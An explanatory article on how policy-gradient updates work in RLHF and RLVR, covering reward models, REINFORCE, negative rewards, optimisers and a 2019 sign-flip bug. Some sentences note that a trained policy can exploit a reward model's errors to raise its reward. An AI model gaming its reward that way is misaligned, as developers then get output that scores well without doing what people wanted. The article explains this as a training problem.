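# Policy gradient updates in reinforcement learning from human feedback

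## How a language model is trained on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. The model writes responses to prompts, and a second model, trained on human comparisons, gives each response a number called the reward. A calculation called the policy gradient then changes the first model so that highly rewarded responses become more probable. Developers use RLHF for qualities such as politeness and harmlessness, which are hard to define with a formula. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that, for these qualities, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

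In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are pieces of text.

### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which usually becomes the two tokens "learn" and "-ing". A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it, and Llama 3's contains 128,000, according to the same tutorial. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to these probabilities. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

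The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities. Training a model means changing its weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early RLHF experiment in which OpenAI researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the text before it:

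$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})$$

Here $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.02. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $3\times10^{-151}$, which is too small for many number formats. Programs therefore use the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability is −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91 for the three tokens and about −347 for the 500 tokens. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable response.

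A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises some quantity by 0.002, the slope for that weight is 2. Software finds all the slopes in one sweep by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. Each slope is then multiplied by the learning rate, a small positive number, to give the change in the weight. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.02. Real learning rates are far smaller; Ziegler and colleagues used 0.0000141 for one group of tasks and about half that for another. Most developers also use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's change according to its recent slopes.

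### One cycle of training

RLHF starts from a model that has already been trained. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors and first had them write good answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning began from this supervised fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of it, called the reference model, is kept for comparison throughout.

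Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training cycle. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model takes in each prompt with its response and returns one number. The reference model computes the probability it would have given to the same text, which shows how far the policy has moved. The optimiser uses these numbers to compute a gradient and change the policy's weights. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy and new prompts. Ziegler and colleagues ran their policy through 2 million responses, which took roughly 2,000 rounds for the simpler tasks, where each batch had 1,024 responses.

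The policy's episodes are short compared with those of a game-playing program. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. The reward covers the whole response, however many tokens it contains.

People don't need to rate anything inside this loop. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the contractors' opinions influenced the policy only through the reward model. This saves a lot of labour, but it makes the policy depend on how well the reward model scores text unlike the text people compared. Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model as the policy changed. On a summarisation task, labelers preferred the resulting policy over one trained against a fixed reward model 71% of the time. The extra work made almost no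 difference on two tasks about writing style.

### From comparisons to a reward

The raw data are people's choices between responses to the same prompt. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to score responses with a number, but found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, so they had them pick the best of four responses instead. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

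To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

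The reward model is normally itself a language model, with its last layer replaced. In place of a probability for every token, the new layer produces a single number from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. Training adjusts the weights of this network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of the following loss over all pairs, where $y_w$ is now the response that the person chose:

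$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the chosen response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31, and it rises to 1.31 if the rewards are swapped. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the chosen response's reward relative to the other's.

The reward model predicts choices on which people often differ. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of some labelers predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and the other labelers' choices with 70% accuracy.

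The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. Adding 10, for example, turns the pair above into 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1, the predicted probability is still 73%, and the loss is still 0.31. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of rewards, so Liu and colleagues describe only the differences as statistically identifiable. The constant can also differ between prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt. One could add 10 to every reward for one prompt and subtract 3 from every reward for another without changing the fit.

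*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, reports the results of applying one public reward model to several sets of human comparisons. In the first set, the responses people had chosen received an average reward of 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The gaps are similar, but the levels differ by more than 20 points, so a negative reward need not mean a bad response. The team warns against ranking the datasets by these levels.

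Developers often set the zero point of the reward by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of 0, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the original model.

### The objective

With a reward model in hand, the goal of training fits on one line:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

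The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts from the dataset $D$ and the responses the policy would write to them. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is scaled by $\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned people's preferences, because on less similar text the rewards may be wrong and the policy can exploit the errors to increase its reward. It also helps keep responses varied and coherent, which the reward alone may not ensure.

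The arbitrary zero point of the reward does not change which policy maximizes $J$, because adding 10 to every reward raises $J$ by 10 for every policy.

### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

Some tasks do not need a model of human preferences, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run a piece of code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a check as the reward, and the rest of the training cycle stays much the same. The check takes little computation and gives the same result every time, whereas *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a learned reward model as an approximation in which the policy can find holes. RLVR covers a narrower range of tasks, since no program can verify that a condolence letter is tactful. The boundary between verifiable tasks and others is not always clear. *Step 3.5 Flash*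 (2026), which describes the language model of that name, counts science questions as verifiable but reports using a model to judge the answers, because this worked slightly better than a fixed rule in the developers' tests.

RLHF for language models took shape between 2019 and 2022. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to change a model's writing style. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions, and labelers preferred the answers of its model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the name RLVR to November 2024, and within months DeepSeek had made large-scale RLVR central to the training of R1. By 2026 many developers used both RLHF and RLVR. Chang and colleagues ran their RLVR stages for reasoning and coding first and RLHF last, to limit how long the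 policy could exploit a learned reward. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 39% to 53%. *GLM-5* (2026) instead describes a single general stage that combines fixed rules with learned reward models. The largest companies also still use human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lists "preference selection" among the ways paid workers help to improve its models.

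Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has nonetheless grown. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining for R1 in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, an October 2026 model. Reasoning and agent tasks, many of which a program can check, account for much of this growth. Much of the recent evidence on policy-gradient updates therefore comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The sections below label this evidence because a method that works well with a clean check may work less well with a noisy reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the Mellum 2 team chose RLVR partly to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

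### Why backpropagation stops at the text

Backpropagation works through both the policy and the reward model, but not through the random draw between them. Joining the two networks is therefore not enough to compute the slope of the reward with respect to each of the policy's weights.

Suppose the policy must end a sentence with "good" or "bad", gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and would earn a reward of 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "good" if the number is below 0.6. Say it draws 0.35. Now change a weight slightly, so that the probability of "good" becomes 0.601. The same draw still gives "good" and the reward is still 3, so the slope is zero. A larger change might push the threshold past the drawn number, but then the token flips and the reward jumps from 3 to 1 with nothing in between. In neither case does the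 calculation yield a slope that could guide training. (In RLVR the chain breaks a second time, since an ordinary checking program has no slopes to offer.)

The expected reward, by contrast, changes smoothly with the weights. It is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 before the change and 2.202 after it. But computing it directly means summing over every response the policy could write. Ziegler and colleagues had their policy write continuations of just 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{113}$ different texts.

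The policy gradient estimates the slope of the average reward from the few responses that the policy has generated. Backpropagation still computes the gradients inside the policy, but it starts from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. In the code Lambert gives, the reward is only a number that multiplies these log-probabilities.

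## How a reward becomes a change in the weights

Changing the weights changes how often the policy generates each text, but not the reward for that text. The policy gradient follows from this in a few lines of algebra.

Take a single prompt $x$ and leave out the KL penalty for now. The expected reward is a sum over every response the policy could write, with each reward weighted by the probability of the response:

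$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

To see how $J$ changes with the weights, take the gradient of each term. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a fixed number once the text is fixed, so only the probability has a slope:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{y}r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute, and sampling can't estimate it yet, because the terms no longer contain the probabilities that would make the sum an average. The log-derivative identity puts them back. By the chain rule, the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself:

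$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over the policy's own responses, so developers can estimate it from a sample. They sample some responses from the policy, multiply each response's log-probability gradient by its reward, and take the mean. The log-probability gradient, which statisticians call the score function, is the direction in weight space that most increases the log-probability of a given response.

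We can check the formula on the policy that ends a sentence with "good" (probability 0.6, reward 3) or "bad" (probability 0.4, reward 1). Let $p$ be the probability of "good". The expected reward is $3p+(1-p)$, which has slope 2 in $p$. The formula estimates this slope by multiplying the reward by the slope of the drawn word's log-probability, which is 1/0.6 for "good" and −1/0.4 for "bad". The estimate is therefore 3/0.6 = 5 for "good" and −1/0.4 = −2.5 for "bad". Neither is close to 2, but their average, weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.

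### From responses to tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Lambert's code averages the reward-weighted log-probabilities over the batch, then negates the result because the software minimises a loss and the goal is to raise the reward.

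The calculation doesn't use the slope of $r$ or of anything else outside the policy, so the reward could come from a neural network, a program that runs tests or a person typing in numbers. Lambert's derivation also covers tasks in which an environment reacts to each action. The probabilities of those reactions drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's weights.

The KL penalty looks like an exception. Ziegler and colleagues built it into the reward and trained on

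$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which does contain the weights. Differentiating it properly adds one more term to the gradient, $-\beta$ times the average log-probability gradient. That average is zero. Multiplying each $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by its probability turns it back into $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$, and the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. Programs can therefore treat the penalty as one more fixed number.

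### Three responses

Suppose the policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each has a logit $z$, the raw number that a network produces for an option before the softmax function turns all the numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The policy samples B, whose log-probability is $z_B-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term has a slope of 1 with respect to B's logit. The log-sum, which is subtracted, has a slope with respect to each logit equal to that response's probability. The gradient of B's log-probability is therefore 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B's logit, −0.5 for A's and −0.2 for C's. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the logits change by these amounts.

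Adding $x$ to a logit multiplies its probability by $e^x$, before rescaling. So A goes from 0.5 to 0.303, B from 0.3 to 0.604 and C from 0.2 to 0.164. Dividing by their total, 1.071, gives the new probabilities, about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. If B had earned a reward of −1, every change would have had the opposite sign.

| Response | Probability before | Logit change, reward +1 | Probability after | Logit change, reward −1 | Probability after |
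|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | −0.5 | 0.283 | +0.5 | 0.677 |
| B | 0.300 | +0.7 | 0.564 | −0.7 | 0.122 |
| C | 0.200 | −0.2 | 0.153 | +0.2 | 0.201 |

The negative reward cuts B's probability by 0.178. Almost all of this goes to A, and C gains less than 0.001. The step raises the logit of each unsampled response in proportion to its probability, so the response that was already more likely gains more. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves more generally that, for a single token, a stronger negative step spreads the remaining probability more unevenly among the alternatives, unless they started out equal.

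A larger penalty can lower the probability of a response that the policy did not sample. With a reward of −2 for B, A rises to 0.78 and C falls to 0.17. *SPS* (2026) calls this squeezing and extends the argument to whole sequences, where penalising an unlikely sequence concentrates probability on the most likely one. Penalising the most likely response has the opposite effect. A reward of −1 for A instead of B would have made the probabilities more even, at about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26.

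A penalty also differs from an entropy bonus, an extra term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that such a bonus shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, even when the likely tokens are correct and the unlikely ones are implausible. A penalty on a sampled mistake keeps the alternatives in the same order of probability.

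In this example, each response has its own logit. A language model computes all its logits from shared weights, so a gradient step on one response can also affect the others in ways the table doesn't show.

### Williams's rule

The update is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for neural networks with randomly behaving units. His rule for the change in a weight has three factors:

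$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(r-b)\,e,\qquad e=\frac{\partial\ln g}{\partial w}$$

The first, $\alpha$, is the learning rate, which must not be negative. The second is the reward minus a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the output. Subtracting it can make the updates less noisy. In the third, $g$ is the probability of the output that the unit produced, and Williams called $e$ the "characteristic eligibility" of the weight. He named the method REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility".

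Eligibility is easiest to understand in Williams's simplest unit, which outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through the logistic function to get $p$. The eligibility of a weight with input $x$ is $(y-p)\,x$, where $y$ is the output. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and the input is 0.5. If the unit outputs 1, the eligibility is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it outputs 0, the eligibility is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. If the input is 0, the eligibility is also 0, and the weight doesn't change whatever the reward is.

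The eligibility of a weight is the slope of the output's log-probability with respect to that weight. It is large when a small change in the weight would have made the output much more or much less probable. It measures sensitivity at the current weights, which is narrower than measuring what caused the output. In modern notation, the eligibilities of all the weights form the log-probability gradient.

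Williams proved that, if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. If the rates differ, the average update still never points in a direction that lowers the expected reward. The proof requires that the rates do not depend on the sampled output, so it does not strictly cover AdamW, which rescales updates using gradients computed from the sampled outputs. Williams had no general proof that training converges, and in the simulations he reported, the method tended to settle on local optima, which are better than anything nearby but not necessarily the best available.

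A second theorem covers episodes of several steps with one reward at the end, as when a language model writes a response. The update only requires keeping a running total of each weight's eligibilities and multiplying it by the reward when the episode ends. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward and learning rate are both 1. If we again treat the logits as free parameters, the update raises the logits of the sampled tokens by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. All three tokens get the same reward, whether or not they contributed to it, and the logit of the least likely token rises the most.

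### Supervised learning with a signed weight

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given texts by raising their log-probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets its gradient beside the policy gradient. Written as directions of increase, they are

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

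In supervised fine-tuning, the text $y^*$ comes from a dataset and every text has a weight of 1. In the policy gradient, the policy writes the text and the reward is the weight. Backpropagation works the same way in both cases for any given text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses this similarity to introduce REINFORCE, starting from rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune on the model's good responses and discard the rest. REINFORCE keeps all the responses and gives the worse ones a smaller or negative weight.

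If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, and the model is trained only on its own correct answers, as in supervised learning. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) shows that this update and the supervised one point in the same direction and differ only in size. Williams had already noted a related result for a single unit with two possible outputs, where rewards of 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate turn REINFORCE into an older algorithm called linear reward-inaction, which updates only after successes. That algorithm always settles on a single output, with some chance that it is the worse one.

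Fine-tuning on correct answers moves the logits in the same direction as the average REINFORCE update only while the policy being trained is the one that generated the answers. Suppose B and C are both correct in the three-response example. Fine-tuning then has a fixed target, the original policy restricted to its correct answers: 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The first step changes the logits in proportion to the gap between this target and the current probabilities, which is −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The average REINFORCE update is half as large, at −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that this ratio always equals the success rate, which is 0.5 here. After the first step, more fine-tuning on the same answers moves the policy towards the 60:40 split between B and C, whereas REINFORCE draws new answers after each step, and on average B's lead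 over C keeps growing.

A second limit is that REINFORCE gives more weight to the prompts in a batch that the policy already answers well. If the policy answers one prompt correctly 90 times out of 100 and another 10 times out of 100, REINFORCE adds up 90 gradients for the first and 10 for the second. Some developers instead average the gradients over the correct answers to each prompt, which gives the two prompts equal weight. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this version maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, provided sampling continues until a correct answer turns up, whereas REINFORCE maximises the average success rate. Under the logarithm, an improvement from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 45% to 90%.

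REINFORCE can also be viewed as supervised learning when rewards take values other than 0 and 1, as long as none is negative. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes REINFORCE in this case as imitating a target in which each response's probability is multiplied by its reward. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, the products are 0.5, 0.6 and 0. Dividing each by their sum gives target probabilities of about 45% for A, 55% for B and 0% for C.

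*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) also writes supervised learning as a policy gradient, for the prediction of a single token. The policy receives a reward only when it samples the token in the dataset, and the reward is 1 divided by that token's probability. The reward is 2 for a correct token with a probability of 0.5, and 100 for one with a probability of 0.01. The larger rewards for less likely tokens make up for how seldom the policy samples them. Ordinary rewards include no such correction, so a policy that almost never writes a good answer gets few chances to learn it, while supervised learning trains on the answer directly from the dataset.

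### What negative weights add

Negative weights do not change the direction of the update when it is averaged over many responses from the current policy. Suppose again that only B is correct. With a reward of 0 for wrong answers, the average changes in the logits of A, B and C are −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. With a reward of −1 for wrong answers, they are −0.30, +0.42 and −0.12, twice as large in the same direction. The direction stays the same because the average log-probability gradient is zero, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the average update.

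In any one batch, the choice between 0 and −1 as the reward for a failure can make a large difference. If the policy fails a hard problem eight times out of eight, rewards of 0 produce no update, while rewards of −1 make all eight answers less probable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists this as a drawback of discarding failures, because hard problems yield few successes and most of the computation used to write answers is wasted. But a failure is less informative than a success, because a positive weight raises the probability of one particular text, whereas a negative weight moves probability to whatever else the policy was likely to write, right or wrong.

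In RLHF, the sign of the weight also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. If even preferred responses tend to have negative rewards, as in one of the datasets Chang and colleagues examined, an update without a baseline would push down the probabilities of most responses in the batch, good and bad, though it would push harder on the worse ones.

Negative weights can also make training unstable, because a log-probability has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. In the three-response example, the push on B's logit grows from 0.7 towards 1 as B becomes rarer, so repeated penalties keep lowering it. When the policy generates its own training text, the problem partly corrects itself, since a response that has become rare seldom appears in a batch. With a fixed set of bad examples, the penalties continue however rare the responses become, so nothing stops the fall. *Tapered Off-Policy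 REINFORCE* notes that removing the negative examples gives the objective an upper bound and keeps training stable. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning on good and bad responses together, treats stability as the main difficulty.

### A reversed sign

In 2019, a bug flipped the sign of the reward while Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy tone. The bug was introduced when the code was reorganised. The team had instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative" and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful.

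On its own, this would probably have produced gibberish. The training reward was $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and reversing all of it turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language. Even without such a bonus, a policy trained with no penalty at all continued one love story with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out. In effect, the policy trained on

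$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy still had to write like the original model, but it now received the highest reward for the text that the reward model rated lowest. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes this result as "maximally bad output".

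The derivation explains why the failure was so thorough. Rewards averaged 0 on text from the original model, so some responses had negative rewards, and the bug made these positive, turning −3 into +3, for example. The worst-rated text therefore had the largest positive weights in each update, which made it more common in the next batch. If the bug had only penalised happy text, probability would have moved to whatever else the model was likely to write. The outcome would have been the same even if the reward model had been entirely accurate about people's preferences.

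OpenAI has not published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by two writers who use the names Jai and Writer, suggests that someone may have deleted a minus sign from a variable that the program used twice. This is a guess, though it would fit the double reversal.

The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeler who saw something wrong could halt training.

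## Which weights move, and what moves with them

The log-probability gradient, like Williams's eligibility, measures only how sensitive a response's log-probability is to small changes in each weight. It doesn't measure a weight's contribution, which is how much probability the response would lose without that weight. Yet people often describe the policy gradient as a way to find the weights responsible for a good response and strengthen them. Lambert's textbook, for example, sums it up as "computing which parameters contribute to an action" and whether to make that action more or less likely, although the equation above that sentence gives only the sensitivity.

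### Sensitivity and contribution

A policy with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the gap. Let it give a response with probability $\sigma(w)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and let $w=10$:

$$\pi=\sigma(10)\approx0.99995,\qquad\frac{d\log\pi}{dw}=1-\sigma(10)\approx0.000045$$

The slope is so small that a gradient step on this response barely changes the weight $w$. Yet the policy's near-certainty depends entirely on $w$, since setting it to 0 drops the probability from 0.99995 to 0.5. The weight moves substantially only when the policy samples the other response, which happens about once in 22,000 draws.

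At $w=0$, the slope is 0.5, about 11,000 times as large as at $w=10$, but removing the weight changes nothing because it is already zero. The slope and the effect of removal are related, since integrating the slope from 0 to 10 gives the whole change in log-probability, 0.69. But the gradient contains only the slope at the current value, and the curve flattens long before 10.

For a single response, the reward scales the changes in all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Across a batch, if a weight has positive slopes in well-rewarded responses and negative slopes in badly rewarded ones, its changes add up, while those of other weights partly cancel. The total shows which small changes would raise the average reward, but it is little evidence of which weights the policy relied on.

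### How backpropagation distributes the slopes

A typical layer multiplies a list of inputs $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce its outputs, $h=Wx$. By the time backpropagation reaches this layer, it has already computed $\delta$, the slope of the log-probability with respect to each output. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, write out the next step, which in terms of the log-probability is

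$$\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i\,x_j,\qquad\nabla_W\log\pi=\delta x^{\top}$$

The slope for a weight is the slope of the output it feeds, multiplied by the input it receives. For example, two inputs, both equal to 2, might reach the same output through weights of 3 and 0.01. If the output's slope is 0.3, both weights have a slope of 0.6. But removing the first weight would lower the output by 6, while removing the second would lower it by only 0.02.

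A weight's size affects the slopes in the layer before it. Backpropagation multiplies the output's slope by each connecting weight and passes the result back, which gives 0.9 for the first input and 0.003 for the second. Through this output, earlier weights that feed the first input therefore receive slopes 300 times as large as those that feed the second.

The policy uses the same matrices for every token of every response, so the slopes for one response are a sum of such products, one for each position in the text. A weight that helps with grammar, arithmetic and politeness gets one combined slope, and backpropagation doesn't reserve weights for a particular response or topic. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with RLVR and found non-zero slopes for about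 99% of the weights at each step.

### From slopes to steps

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to its slope. AdamW instead keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for its recent slopes and $v$ for their squares. Leaving aside some corrections, its step is

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the slopes are those of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's slope stays at 0.000045, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both settle at 0.000045 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. A weight with a steady slope of 0.5 moves exactly as far, whereas under SGD it would move 11,000 times as far. If the slope keeps flipping between 0.5 and −0.5, $m$ stays close to 0 and the weight barely moves. AdamW's steps thus depend more on how consistent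 a slope is than on how large it is.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimisers AdamW and SGD in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the experiments used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that judges each response against others to the same prompt. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks after training with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD, which needed a much larger learning rate. AdamW had visibly changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%. Since changes to such different sets of weights gave nearly the same accuracy, which weights move depends partly on the optimiser, and a list of them can't be used to identify the weights that produced good answers.

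The team also measured how well each new gradient agreed with AdamW's running average of past ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agreement was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RLVR, where the gradients changed direction from one step to the next. This may be why the running averages helped little.

### What a step does to other responses

A short calculation shows how far a step on one response carries over to others that share its weights. Take a plain gradient step on response $y$ with advantage $A$, which in the simplest case is the reward minus a baseline:

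$$\Delta\theta=\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

For a small step, the log-probability of any other response $y'$ changes by roughly the sum of its slopes, each multiplied by the change in that weight. Substituting the step gives the spillover formula:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta A\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x'),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

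The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a policy has three weights, with gradients of (1, 0.5, 0) for $y$ and (0.5, 0.5, 1) for $y'$. Their inner product is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 2, the log-probability of $y'$ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Its probability is multiplied by $e^{0.15}$, an increase of about 16%, although the policy never sampled it. The probability of $y$ rises by about 28%. The third weight does not move, even though $y'$ is more sensitive to it than to the other two.

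If the advantage were −2, $y'$ would become about 14% less likely. Penalizing a bad response can therefore make a good one less likely if their gradients are similar. If the inner product of their gradients is negative, the effect reverses, and rewarding one response makes the other less likely.

In the earlier example with three responses, each had its own logit. The inner products of B's gradient with those of A and C were −0.42 and −0.12, so both lost probability when B was rewarded. The formula is only approximate for a step that large, and A's log-probability fell by 0.57. Shared weights can make the inner product of two responses' gradients positive, as with $y$ and $y'$. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if $y$ and $y'$ answer the same prompt and both gain probability, some other response must lose it. But $y'$ can also answer a different prompt, including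 one that never appears in training.

The outer products from backpropagation show when spillover is large. For one weight matrix and one position in each text, the inner product splits into two factors:

$$\big\langle\delta x^{\top},\,\delta' x'^{\top}\big\rangle=(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(x\cdot x')$$

The first factor is large when the two texts' log-probabilities respond similarly to changes in the layer's outputs, and the second is large when the texts produce similar inputs to the layer. Both factors may be large for two polite refusals, for instance, which is how training on single responses can strengthen a whole trait.

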